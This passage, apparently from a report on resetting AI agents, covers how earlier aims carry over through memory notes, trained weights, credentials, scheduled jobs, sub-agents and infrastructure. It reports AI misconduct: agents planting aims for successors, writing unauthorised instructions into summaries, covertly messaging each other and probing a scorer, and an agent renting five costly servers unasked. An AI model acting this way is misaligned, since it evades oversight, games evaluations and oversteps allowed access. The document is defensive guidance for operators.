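As a control, Das and colleagues ran the same pairs of sessions with a neutral prompt for the first agent, which could still write anything to memory. In these runs, the second agent never took the unwanted action. In a scenario at a bank's fraud desk, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze an innocent customer's account in 0 of 8 control runs, but in 7 of 8 runs after inheriting a note from an agent that had the aim. This rules out recurrence as the main explanation, because the model and the task alone did not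 produce the aim.

Three further tests bear directly on how to reset an agent:

- **Waiting.** Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, in ten combinations of model and scenario. In eight of these, the sessions added a lot of new text to the memory. The aim stayed almost fully effective to the end in five of the eight. It faded in the three most harmful scenarios, in one case because an intervening agent noticed the note and saved a warning about it.
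- **Changing the model.** In half of the pairs they tested, a note was at least as effective when a different model inherited it. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on its own notes in 1 of 8 runs and on notes from the weaker GPT-5 Mini in 5 of 8.
- **Removing the memory tool.** The first agents then wrote the aim to an ordinary file in 74 percent of sessions. The second agents acted on it in 11 percent of runs, compared with 71 percent for the same combinations when memory was available. The main obstacle was that the second agent had to find and open the file.

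Clearing the memory store reduces the risk of carry-over but does not eliminate it if the operator keeps the old workspace. Replacing the model but keeping the notes may not reduce the risk at all.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers created the aims and searched for prompts that would produce the behaviour, so the percentages show that it can happen, not how often it does. There are some signs of the behaviour outside such experiments. Das and colleagues cite OpenAI reports of models writing unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries, and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left notes for other runs on an improvised message board.

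An earlier run can also cause harm without passing on any unwanted aim. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's behaviour changes as ordinary memories accumulate. In the first test, an email agent working through messages from Enron committed more violations over time, but so did an agent with no memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive.

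To separate the two causes, the researchers saved the agent's memory at intervals and asked the same 40 questions each time, without adding the answers to it. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory answered the same question safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. With most of the eight memory designs, violations increased as the memory grew. Designs that searched far back reached violation rates of about 30 to 50 percent on the synthetic data, while a design that used only recent items usually stayed between 10 and 20 percent. Everyday rates would be lower, because the researchers had chosen questions likely to cause violations.

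They found a similar pattern in agents that store notes as plain files. In one of their examples, an agent writes a workflow note for checking a server's health, then follows it in a later session and exposes passwords. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes made agents more likely to expose credentials in tasks like this, in all seven combinations of model and software. No agent flagged the problem. Together with the 100-session test by Das and colleagues, this gives reason to doubt that an old note loses its influence as newer ones accumulate.

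Researchers sometimes write an agent's history themselves, which can give misleading results. In *Experience Rot* (2026), six models worked on tasks where their earlier experience was out of date. They succeeded 46 percent of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, and 88 percent of the time when the researchers had written a history that ended with a careful check, which the agents copied. This is less of a concern in the main experiments by Das and colleagues and by Menon and colleagues, where a model produced the inherited text. An operator testing a reset should likewise use leftovers from real runs.

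### When training has changed the weights

The agents above all carried something forward without any change to their weights. An ordinary reset leaves the weights alone, which is harmless if they are the same as before the run. But if a developer trains the model on records of the agent's own work, as *Darwin Mobile Agent* proposes for agents that operate phones, an ordinary reset won't remove what the model learned from them.

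Let w₀ be the weights before training and R the records of the agent's runs. Training produces new weights:

w₁ = T(w₀, R)

Each training step makes small changes to a very large number of weights. Deleting the records R later doesn't change the trained weights w₁, so the operator can delete every transcript, note, index and backup and still have a model whose behaviour depends on them. The operator also can't remove a single lesson from the weights, because no separate part of them corresponds to a particular note.

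It is less clear how much of an aim would survive this way. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Cloud and colleagues, which found that models can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in training data. If so, reading through the records before training might miss some of these traits. But Das and colleagues gave their agents aims through prompts, and they don't claim that aims acquired in training would behave the same way.

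The most reliable remedy is to restore the old weights, w₀, or to retrain from them without the run's records. Both require a saved copy of those weights, and restoring them also discards anything useful the model learned in the same training. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of selected data from a trained model without starting again. The operator of a hosted model usually can't do any of this, because the provider holds the weights.

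The definition of a fresh start assumed that the model doesn't depend on the earlier run, which is false for the trained weights w₁. Unless the operator tests the new model and deliberately adds it to the retained set, what its weights learned from the run is residue.

The same problem can invalidate the test that distinguishes carry-over from recurrence, because the control runs use the same model version. If the developer trained that version on the earlier run, the old aim may appear equally often in both groups and look like recurrence. The operator needs another set of control runs that use w₀ to detect this carry-over through training.

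## Live credentials

The invoice script from the earlier example runs without notes or a conversation. It can send its emails each morning because the company's mail service accepts its key. Resetting the agent doesn't disable that key, so an operator who wants the emails to stop also has to revoke it at the mail service.

### Forgetting, deleting, expiry and revocation

Clearing the conversation removes a key from the agent's context window, but the next instance can read it again from a settings file. Deleting that file still leaves any copy on a rented server. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. Deleting one file will probably miss some of them.

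Expiry and revocation take effect at the service that accepts the credential. The service rejects a credential after its expiry date, and revocation cancels it before then. Either one disables every copy, including copies nobody has found, so only these two end the credential's authority.

Deleting a credential before revoking it can make it harder to revoke. Many services use the OAuth standard to give an application limited access to a user's account through tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires a revocation request to contain the token and come from the application that received it. An operator who has deleted the only known copy needs another way to revoke it, such as the service's settings page.

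The server answers a revocation request with the same success code whether it has revoked the token or doesn't recognise it, so if the token was mistyped, the revocation still appears to have worked. It is safer to keep the old credential somewhere secure, revoke it, try a harmless request with it, and delete it once the service has refused that request.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that would revoke all of a user's tokens at once and make the user log in again. This would help an operator who can't list the tokens, but the proposal is still a draft.

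### The main kinds of credential

| Credential | How long it usually lasts | What can remain after the agent's files are gone | How the operator ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key (a fixed string that a program sends with each request) | Often until somebody revokes it | Any other copy | Revoke it at the service that issued it |
| Access token | Minutes or hours | Any other copy, until it expires | Revoke it if the accepting service checks for revocation; otherwise wait |
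| Refresh token (used to obtain new access tokens) | Days, months or no fixed limit | The ability to obtain new access tokens | Revoke it at the server that issued it |
| Browser session | Set by the website | The website's record of the login, which makes a copied cookie work | Log out at the website, from all devices if possible |
| SSH key (used to log in to servers) | No limit unless somebody sets one | The matching public key on each server | Remove the public key from every server and close open connections |
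| Cloud role (a set of permissions that people or machines can take on) | The role is permanent; the credentials it provides are temporary | Any machine that may still use the role | Remove the right to use the role, then revoke the existing sessions |
| Account the agent opened | Until somebody closes it | The account, with its own password, sessions and keys | Take control of the account, revoke its keys and close it |

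API keys are simple to revoke but easy to misuse until then. NIST points out that a key doesn't prove who is using it, so any person or program with a copy can call the service.

SSH login uses a pair of keys. The user keeps the private key, and the server keeps the matching public key in a list of keys allowed to log in. An agent with access to a server can add its own public key to that list. Deleting the agent's private key doesn't change the list, and removing the public key usually doesn't disconnect anyone already logged in.

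Accounts the agent opened itself are the easiest to overlook because the operator may not know they exist. Suppose an agent signs up for a hosting service with an email address it controls and saves the password in its notes. Clearing the notes locks the operator out but leaves the account open. The operator can find the account by looking for confirmation emails and charges, then recover it through the email address. The operator should change the recovery address as well as the password, because anyone who controls the old address might be able to get back in.

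### Why a revoked token can still work

In OAuth, one server issues tokens and another service accepts them. Lodderstedt and colleagues distinguish two designs. In one, the token is a reference number that the accepting service checks with the issuer at every request, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. In the other, the token is self-contained, and the service can check it without contacting the issuer.

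Suppose the invoice script uses a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes:

1. At 8:59, the issuer creates the token. It contains the permitted actions and an expiry time of 9:59, and the issuer signs it so that nobody can alter it.
2. The script stores a copy on the rented server.
3. At 9:00, the operator resets the agent and revokes the token. The issuer records the revocation.
4. At 9:30, the script presents its copy to the mail service. The signature is correct and the expiry time hasn't passed, so the mail service sends the emails without consulting the issuer's record.
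5. At 9:59, the token expires and the mail service begins to reject it.

The token was one minute old at the reset, so it worked for another 59 minutes. An operator can avoid this delay only if the service that accepts the token has some way to detect revocations. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the standard doesn't define a way to do this for self-contained tokens. Even when the issuer can revoke a token immediately, the change may take time to reach all of the issuer's servers.

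Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, can't revoke temporary credentials after AWS has issued them, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS evaluates the permissions behind them at every request, so a customer can make unexpired credentials useless by denying those permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that such a change may not take effect for a few minutes.

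The operator may also need to deny a permission explicitly rather than just remove it from a user's policy. Some resources, such as a storage area, can have their own policy that grants access. AWS explains that this grant remains in place after the removal, but an explicit denial overrides it.

### Credentials that can be renewed

A leftover program doesn't need a long-lived access token if it has a refresh token, which it can present to the issuer to get a new access token with no person involved. If the operator revokes only the access token, the program may have another one a few seconds later.

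Revoking the refresh token stops the renewals, but it may not stop the last access token. Lodderstedt and colleagues require issuers to support revocation of refresh tokens and only recommend it for access tokens. Where an issuer doesn't support it, access tokens already issued remain usable. If R is the time at which renewal stops and L is the lifetime of an access token, the last possible use is at

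R + L

Suppose the operator resets the agent at 9:00 but doesn't find and revoke the refresh token until 9:20. With 60-minute access tokens, the script could keep sending emails until 10:20.

A cloud role creates a similar problem. An operator can attach a role to a rented server so that programs on it receive temporary credentials automatically. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that revokes a role's active sessions. The button adds a rule that denies all access to credentials issued before a cutoff, which AWS sets about 30 seconds in the future to allow for delays. The rule doesn't affect later credentials, so if the leftover server still has the role, it will eventually fetch new ones that work.

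The operator has to first stop the server from getting new credentials, by detaching its role or changing who may use the role, and then revoke the existing sessions. If the operator revokes the sessions first, the server could fetch new credentials before it loses access to the role.

### When expiry is enough

AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* says that because temporary credentials expire, customers don't have to "explicitly revoke them when they're no longer needed". This is sometimes right. Suppose a credential lasts 15 minutes, the AWS minimum, and only permits reading one customer list. If nothing left over from the run can obtain another credential, and the operator waits 15 minutes before starting the next run, revocation would add very little.

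The advice fails if the operator can't wait. Temporary AWS credentials can last up to 36 hours, depending on how the customer obtains them. Credentials for an assumed role last one hour by default and can last up to 12 hours, according to the AWS security blog. An operator who resets an agent because it was deleting files can't reasonably leave its access open for the rest of the day. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, which covers access for outside product providers, recommends revoking access early if there are security concerns or the work finishes early.

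Expiry also doesn't undo changes made with the credential. A run with permission to create users could create one with a permanent key, which would keep working after the temporary credential expired. The button that revokes active sessions wouldn't disable that key either, because its rule compares issue times, which AWS records only for temporary credentials.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, also point out that before a token is revoked, it may already have created another token or started a job that never checks the first token again. They consider short lifetimes effective only when the issuer controls every use and the operator has also dealt with derived credentials and jobs already accepted. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes software that blocks everything that depends on a grant when the grant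 expires. This requires a record of what each item was derived from, which may not exist for a permanent key created incidentally.

The run may also have read other people's secrets. Kovrr's *Decommissioning AI Agents* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells tools for managing agents, notes that an agent with access to a shared password store could have copied everything in it. Those passwords still work after the agent's own access is closed, so Kovrr recommends replacing them when the agent is retired. An operator should also replace them during a reset if the old run could have saved them somewhere.

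Short-lived credentials are still useful because they limit the damage from copies the operator never finds. The operator can let them expire instead of revoking them only if their permissions are narrow, the reset isn't urgent, and renewal has stopped.

### Acting as the user or under a separate identity

Some agents act inside a user's session, so their actions appear to the website or company system as the user's. Others have their own identity, with separate credentials and permissions. How difficult or disruptive it is to revoke an agent's access depends largely on which arrangement the operator chose.

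Kovrr argues that an agent in a user's session needs no separate process for ending its access, because removing the person's access also removes the agent's. That works when the person leaves the company, but in a reset the person usually stays and needs to keep working. The operator can end the session, but this logs the user out and interrupts any other program using the session. If the agent also has the user's password, it can log in again, so the user has to change the password too.

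This arrangement also makes leftovers harder to find. Because the agent's actions appear under the user's name, the operator may not be able to tell whether the agent or the user created a new API key. NIST says that sharing credentials this way creates gaps in accountability. Kovrr suggests asking whether any way of cutting off the agent also locks out a person. If so, the agent is using somebody else's credentials.

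If the agent has its own identity, the operator can disable the agent without disturbing anyone. But somebody has to create that identity, limit its permissions and remember that it exists. The identity also keeps working after the person who set it up has left the company, so the operator can't rely on the usual procedure for departing staff to disable it.

A separate identity for each run would suit resets even better. The operator could search the logs for everything that run did and revoke its access without affecting the next run's. In NIST's draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

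The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge of the project, links to a summary of the responses on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and still invites comments. NIST plans a practice guide, but its blog post already says that short-lived agents are common and that their credentials and permissions should be short-lived too.

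### Keys that several agents share

Suppose three agents use the same key to the company's mail service. One sends invoice reminders, one answers support questions and one sends delivery notices. If the operator resets the invoice agent, revoking the key also stops the other two agents, but keeping it leaves the old invoice script with access.

The operator can avoid this choice by giving each of the other agents a new key, checking that the new keys work, and then revoking the shared one. The old script keeps its access until then, so in an emergency it may be better to revoke the shared key first and accept the interruption. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key from the start so that the operator can see which agent is responsible for charges. Separate keys also let the operator revoke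 one agent's access without interrupting the others.

Replacing a shared key can fail if the new key is stored in the same place as the old one. A leftover script that reads the key from a shared settings file each morning will pick up the new one, so the operator has to restrict access to the file too. Greene has also used software that gives agents access on demand without showing them the credentials. This prevents an agent from copying a key into its notes, but the operator still has to remove the old run's right to use that software.

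Shared cloud roles present the same difficulty, because revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone using it, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. AWS also lets a customer deny a single session by its name or by a label called the source identity. The source identity is more reliable because nobody can change it once it is set. It also carries over if the session is used to take on another role, while the session's name can change. But the operator must arrange for the label before the run begins, since it can't be added to an existing session.

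Zhu and Wang consider a worker program that serves two authorisations, A and B. Under A, the worker has accepted a job and made a reservation with an outside provider. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes the original token and sees the local process exit, the worker can still complete the reservation. Deleting the worker would also stop legitimate work under B, but keeping it may let work that began under A continue under B's authorisation.

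They propose that each provider refuse any new act that depends on A. The worker may continue only with work that B authorises independently, and the system must record that change explicitly. If a provider can't confirm that it has blocked A, the protocol reports the result as indeterminate rather than assuming success after a delay. In their tests, an already scheduled act went through when the authorisation was ended only at its source. The act was rejected in both runs where the authorisation was also blocked at the receiving end. The tests were a handful of runs of the researchers' own software, with no real providers, so they show that the two steps differ but not how real services behave.

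### When a valid credential no longer carries permission

A credential may still work after the permission behind it has ended, as when the finance manager withdrew permission for the invoice reminders. Under authority monotonicity, the first of five rules from Ding and colleagues, an expired permission can't justify a new act, even if the credential still works. The rule also allows permission to narrow over time but never to silently widen again.

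In symbols, which are an addition here, let A(t) be the set of actions that a grant permits at time t. Unless somebody makes a new grant,

A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁), for every t₂ later than t₁

and the agent may perform an action at time t only if that action is in A(t).

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains why checking the credential isn't enough. Suppose a manager allows an agent to buy one laptop. The agent sends the order, but the connection times out before the shop confirms it. The payment credential is still valid, so if the agent tries again it may buy a second laptop. The same thing can happen if the agent passes the task to two other agents and each is allowed to buy one.

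In the paper's remedy, the system reserves part of the permitted quantity before each purchase. It checks and reserves in one indivisible step so that two agents can't both claim the last item. It also records which version of the permission it relied on and checks whether anyone has revoked it.

A reset can break this rule by deleting too much. If the operator erases the record that the laptop purchase used up the permission, but keeps the permission and the payment credential, the next instance can buy another laptop. A(t) has then grown from nothing back to one laptop without a new decision by the manager. Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. The retained set should therefore include the record of used permissions.

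Permission can also lapse because circumstances change, even if nobody withdraws it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight production agents, tested three agent systems, and found that permission a user had properly given could still be exploited after the context that justified it had changed. Ding and colleagues found almost no research on retiring a token when its permission lapses, or on recording which credential authorised each outside effect.

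A reset also changes the agent's circumstances. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an old permission still covers an agent after its model, memory or task has changed. Many systems never check this during a session, while others ask the user to confirm every protected action, which NIST warns can train people to click "allow" without reading. A reset is a natural time to review permissions without asking the user about every action. The operator can let every permission from the old run lapse and grant the new run only what its task needs.

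## Running processes, scheduled jobs and sub-agents

Revoking the mail key stops the invoice emails, but the rented server's scheduler still starts the script at nine each morning. The script fails each time, but it could work again if somebody later puts a new key where it looks for one. To end this activity, an operator has to look for programs running now, triggers that will start a program or an agent later, and sub-agents, each with its own context and tools. A list of running programs doesn't show triggers and often doesn't show sub-agents.

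### How a program outlives the conversation

A process is one running copy of a program, with its own memory and an identifying number. Almost every process is started by another process, called its parent. When an agent asks to run a project's tests, the harness typically starts a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, and the shell starts the test program. Clearing the conversation changes what the harness sends to the model next, but it doesn't stop the test program.

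Closing the harness may not end the test program either, because a child process can keep running after its parent exits. According to the Linux man-pages entry *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024), the orphaned process's new parent is its nearest living ancestor that has registered for the role. If there is none, the new parent is process 1, the first program the system started. In a container, it is normally the container's own process 1, according to a draft manual page in Biederman's *For review* (2013).

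The new parent receives a signal when the orphan exits, but adopting the orphan doesn't stop it. The process list shows the new parent instead of the agent's shell, so the operator has to recognise the program by its command, start time or working directory.

### Leftover programs in Cursor and Antigravity

In the forum thread *Possible memory leak with test command?*, a user of a December 2025 build of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, found test programs still running after many conversations had ended. The Cursor team replied that this was a known issue and that the agent's background terminal processes "don't shut down properly after a session ends". The test program was in watch mode, so it reran the tests whenever files changed and never finished on its own. After the user gave the agent a command that runs the tests only once, no more test programs were left running.

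A second thread, *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, describes four test programs that ran for 19 to more than 25 hours in a Linux environment on Windows, each using about 100 percent of a processor core. They kept running after Cursor closed and didn't appear in any of its terminals, and the user could no longer open the conversation that had started them. The Cursor team again confirmed a known bug. The wrapper that sandboxes commands can hang, and when the agent tries again, nothing cleans up the earlier attempt. The suggested workaround bypasses the wrapper and so removes the sandbox's protection.

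Antigravity, Google's coding tool, left tool servers running. These are the programs that connect an agent to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends* reports 1,706 leftover copies of one server, which connects to a database, after about 11 days of normal use. Smaller servers were also accumulating, but the user noticed them only later because they used so little memory. This is one user's account, without confirmation from Google.

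These reports show that the failure occurs, but not how often. People post on forums when something goes wrong, and nobody counts the sessions that closed cleanly.

The Antigravity report also explains why stopping one program may not be enough. For each tool server, Antigravity started a shell, which started a package manager, which started the server. If an operator stops only the shell, the other two processes can keep running as orphans. A signal to their process group, a set of processes that the operating system can signal together, reaches all three. The user recommends that Antigravity first send the group a request to terminate and, after a grace period, force any remaining processes to stop.

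Even this can miss a program that has moved to its own process group, as many programs designed to run in the background do. Both threads that report a count of leftover processes suggest stopping programs by name instead, but this can also stop a test that a colleague started on purpose. If the agent ran in its own container, the operator can end every process inside it by stopping the container.

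### A message from nine o'clock

A trigger is an entry in a scheduler's records that specifies a time or condition and something to start. It doesn't need a running program of its own. OpenClaw, a system for running a personal agent, has a scheduler in its central program, the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the jobs are stored in a database, so restarting the Gateway doesn't lose them.

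The following hypothetical day shows how a trigger can carry an aim across a reset:

- **09:00.** An agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. The copying will take most of the day, so the agent schedules a one-off job for 18:00 with the message "The copy is finished. Delete the old database."
- **11:30.** A colleague finds errors in the new database, and the operator decides to keep the old one.
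- **12:00.** The operator clears the conversation, deletes the agent's notes and stops every program the agent started. The process list shows nothing left over.
- **18:00.** The scheduler starts a new instance and puts the message from 09:00 in its context. If the instance has access to the old database, it may delete it.

"The copy is finished" was a prediction at nine, but the instance that reads it at six has no reason to treat it as one. The reset made this worse by deleting the conversation and notes from which the new instance might have learned of the decision at 11:30.

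Current products can produce this sequence. Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers even when the user's laptop is closed, and each run opens a new session. According to Anthropic, the new session treats the saved prompt as its task, not as suspect text it came across while working. The next agent also doesn't have to find and open a file, which was the main obstacle to carrying over aims left in ordinary files in experiments by Das and colleagues. A scheduled message therefore probably carries aims over more reliably than a file does, although those experiments didn't test scheduled messages.

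Anthropic doesn't treat the saved prompt as approval for actions during the run, because the prompt shows only that an authorised session stored it earlier. In the example, the 09:00 message would not be consent to delete the database. It would still be the assignment, though, and the new instance could work towards it as far as its permissions allow.

A cloud task can read from and write to every outside service the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol, unless the user removes some. It reaches them through Anthropic's servers, so wiping the laptop doesn't cut off its access.

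Claude Code has three schedulers, and Anthropic compares them by what has to be running:

| Scheduler | Needs the user's computer on | Needs an open session |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud scheduled task | No | No |
| Desktop scheduled task | Yes | No |
| `/loop`, which repeats a prompt within a session | Yes | Yes |

A `/loop` task is the easiest to end. It stops when the session exits, unless the user has moved the session to the background, which moves the task too. Recurring `/loop` tasks expire after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. An operator can disable this scheduler with a setting, but the setting covers only tasks within sessions.

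A cloud task can start without a schedule, such as when somebody opens a pull request or another program sends it a web request with the right token. A task with only such triggers has no next run time, so an operator who checks only for upcoming runs may overlook it.

A product can also tie its triggers to the session that created or uses them. According to OpenClaw, archiving a session in its software disables every job bound to it, and restoring the session doesn't turn those jobs back on. An operator still has to look for jobs bound to other sessions.

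### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

An agent can give part of its task to a sub-agent, which then works in its own loop. Clearing the parent's conversation doesn't clear the sub-agent's, which still contains the assignment. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* says sub-agents continue after the parent finishes, pauses to wait or times out. They can also start their own sub-agents, up to five levels deep by default.

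Sub-agents can be hard to detect. OpenClaw's sub-agents share the Gateway's process, so the computer's process list may show one program however many of them are working. Claude Code's agent view, a screen for managing background sessions, doesn't list sub-agents as separate rows, according to Anthropic. An operator therefore needs the product's own records of sub-agents as well as the process list. Those records need careful reading because, according to OpenClaw, its counts of active sub-agents don't prove that anything is running.

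Stop commands also differ in what they stop. In OpenClaw, typing `/stop` in the parent's chat cancels its active sub-agents and any that they started. If a program instead sends OpenClaw's ordinary chat-abort request without naming a run, those sub-agents keep running. Shell commands that an agent deliberately started in the background also keep running after an operator stops the run that started them, so the operator has to find and stop them separately.

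A sub-agent that has finished can still set its parent working again if its result has not yet been delivered. In OpenClaw, an explicit stop cancels this pending continuation but keeps the result for inspection.

Ending the program that hosts a sub-agent may only interrupt it. According to OpenClaw, an unfinished sub-agent can resume its task after a Gateway restart without another prompt from the user. Cloudflare, which offers a platform for building agents, describes a command that forcibly stops a running sub-agent but keeps its storage. The sub-agent starts again the next time another program calls it.

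OpenClaw checks the operator's current permissions before it resumes a sub-agent. If the operator connected with a shared token or password and has since replaced it, OpenClaw doesn't continue the old work. Revoking credentials can prevent some sub-agents from resuming, but it doesn't delete their saved conversations.

### Which leftovers still serve an earlier aim

Most of the leftover processes in the Cursor and Antigravity reports were left running by accident and don't serve any goal. A test program in watch mode runs tests when files change. An orphaned tool server holds memory and sometimes a database connection, but it gets no more requests because the conversation that used it has ended.

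A process still serves an earlier aim if, left alone, it will help achieve something the earlier run was trying to achieve. The invoice script meets this test when it has a working key, even though it contains no model and can't plan. An operator can check what the process will do next without a new request, what would result, and whether the process has the access it needs. The operator then compares that result with the old assignment and with anything the agent decided on during the run.

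How much a program slows the computer is a very poor guide to this. The four test programs in Cursor each occupied a processor core for most of a day and achieved nothing, while the job to delete the database uses no processor time until 18:00. Operators who investigate only slow computers will therefore mostly find programs left running by accident.

Sub-agents and newly started instances are more worrying than scripts because they can adapt. If a revoked key blocks a script, the script usually stops with an error or keeps retrying. An agent might instead look for another key or ask a colleague for access.

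A process left running by accident can still prevent a fresh start. If the new run edits a file, an old test program in watch mode may start its tests, which may write to a database that the new run is using. The effect would resemble the delayed write in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment. The operator should clear such programs too, but finding one is not evidence that the earlier agent tried to preserve its work.

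### Why the supervisor has to stop first

A supervisor is a program that watches other programs and may restart them when they stop. The Linux man-pages give restarting a process as one reason a supervisor might need to know that it has ended. Automatic restarts are useful when a web server crashes, but during a reset they can bring back a process the operator has just stopped.

Suppose a supervisor restarts a worker program ten seconds after it exits. The operator stops the worker at 12:00:00 and checks the process list at 12:00:05, when the worker is gone. At 12:00:10 the worker is running again with a new process number. This doesn't happen if the operator first tells the supervisor to stop managing the worker. A scheduler can cause the same problem later, by starting a new copy at the next scheduled time.

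Claude Code's background sessions have such a supervisor, which Anthropic says restarts session processes that exit unexpectedly. On macOS and Linux, if the supervisor stops, the sessions stop too, unless a new supervisor connects within about a minute. Opening agent view starts a new supervisor, so an operator who opens it within that time to check that the sessions have ended may keep them running.

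Stopping the supervisor doesn't delete saved conversations, so a stopped session can usually still resume. Even if Claude Code has since deleted a session's conversation, `claude respawn` can run the session's original prompt again. The operator should stop the session's process, delete its entry, and then check that none of the saved conversations they meant to discard can still be resumed.

With OpenClaw, the operator should cancel the old run's tasks before shutting down the Gateway. OpenClaw doesn't resume sub-agents that were explicitly stopped, but it can resume those interrupted by a shutdown when the Gateway starts again. The operator also has to disable the old run's scheduled jobs, because they survive a restart. If other people's agents use the same Gateway, cancelling only the old run's tasks and jobs avoids interrupting theirs.

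Once neither the supervisor nor the scheduler can restart anything from the old run, the operator can stop the remaining programs by process group or container. The operator should then wait longer than the longest restart delay before making a final check of the process list, the scheduler's jobs and the product's list of sub-agents.

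## Provisioned infrastructure and how it carries earlier aims forward

Provisioned infrastructure consists of the servers, storage, accounts, deployments and network settings that an agent created or had others create. It can continue an old run's work with no agent involved, and it can expose a new instance to that work. For example, stopping every program on a rented server does not remove the server. The provider keeps charging for it, and it may start the same programs again the next time it boots.

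### How infrastructure differs from a process

Unlike a process, a rented server continues to exist when nothing is running on it. The provider usually still charges for its disk after the operator switches the server off.

Infrastructure can also have its own permissions. If the agent attached a cloud role to the server, programs running on it can obtain new tokens without the agent's key.

Some infrastructure automatically replaces what the operator stops. A deployment is a standing instruction to a hosting platform, such as "keep three copies of this program running". If the operator stops one copy, the platform starts another. Cloud providers do the same for whole servers. If an agent asked for a group of five and the operator deletes one, the provider may create a replacement within minutes. The operator has to delete the instruction before removing the copies or servers, just as it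 has to stop a supervisor before the programs it watches.

| What the agent created | What remains when no program is running | How it can affect later events |
|---|---|---|
| Server | A disk and an entry in the provider's records | It can start programs automatically at the next boot |
| Storage | The files | Later runs, and sometimes outsiders, can read them |
| Account | A login with its own permissions | Anyone with the password or a key can act through it |
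| Deployment | The instruction to keep a program running | The platform starts new copies of the program |
| Network setting | A rule or an address | Traffic keeps going where the agent directed it |

### Five servers for a hobby network

In May 2026, an AI agent tried to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise the technologies behind the internet's backbone. Lan Tian, a participant, describes the attempt in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The agent asked the network's administrators to register it, explaining that its user wanted an index of the network. It said it had about a week before the AWS key its user had provided expired. The participants told it to follow the registration guide.

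According to *Runaway AI agent on DN42 & Etiquette for sharing AI output* (2026), a second-hand summary, the agent then submitted a pull request in which it said it had already set up five high-end AWS servers to scan the network every hour. Participants thought this wildly excessive for a community network. About a day later, the operator noticed unexpected charges and shut the agent down. The bill came to $6,531.30, or roughly $270 an hour if the charges built up evenly over 24 hours. Some participants had tried to mislead the agent and waste its paid traffic, which may have increased the bill.

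The servers probably achieved very little for this money. The administrators had not yet accepted the registration, and without it the servers presumably couldn't reach the network they were meant to scan, though they cost the same as if they could.

The key's expiry date would not have limited the bill. AWS checks a key when somebody uses it to create or delete a server, but an existing server keeps running without it. If the key had expired while the servers were still running, the agent could no longer have deleted them.

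This all happened within one run, so it isn't an example of carry-over. But if the operator had only cleared the agent's conversation, the servers would have kept running, and a week at the same rate would have cost about $45,700. The operator would have had to check the AWS account to find them, because the agent's own statements were unreliable; it had invented several DN42 concepts.

### The argument that infrastructure carries aims forward

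The argument has four premises:

1. An agent can fix its aim in code or settings that work without the model.
2. Clearing the context and stored memory doesn't change that code or those settings.
3. They then either serve the aim directly or put data, alerts and half-built work in front of the next instance.
4. The next instance may treat what it finds as its assigned job.

If these claims are true, an earlier aim can affect later events even after the operator has cleared everything the old agent could read. The claim about what a new instance may do matters when the old work needs another agent to continue it. It isn't needed for a server that scans a network every hour, because the server keeps scanning without a new instance.

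We can conclude only that this can happen. How often it does depends mostly on whether new instances find the old work and how they respond to it.

### Aims written into code and settings

An agent asked to index a network has to decide which addresses to scan, how often to scan them, and where to save the results. It needs the model to make these choices, but once it has written them into a program and a schedule, an ordinary computer can carry them out.

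Some agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 did this deliberately. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to break into a program through one particular flaw. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared server that supplies software packages to agents' environments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes scripts that some of these agents left in their test environments. Two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

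The agents were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. The scripts waited for the scorer to read the answer file, then sent a report to the other agents. The successful early reports usually showed only that something had read the file. On July 11, one script sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that wrote that script had already finished, so it couldn't use the result.

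One objection is that servers and scripts have effects but no aims. A scanning program, for example, doesn't want an index of the network.

A server has no aims of its own, but it can still serve the aim of the earlier run that set it up. One way to check whether a leftover does this is to ask whether it would behave differently if the run had pursued a different aim. An agent with no interest in the scorer would not have written a script to report on it, but an idle server of a standard size might look the same whatever the agent was trying to do.

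The objection is right that agents differ from what they leave behind. Code usually can't detect that its purpose has lapsed, just as a sprinkler on a timer runs even in the rain. It may therefore serve the old aim badly or even work against it. For example, a program that scans too often could get its owner banned from the network it is meant to index. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that the agent intended everything its infrastructure later does.

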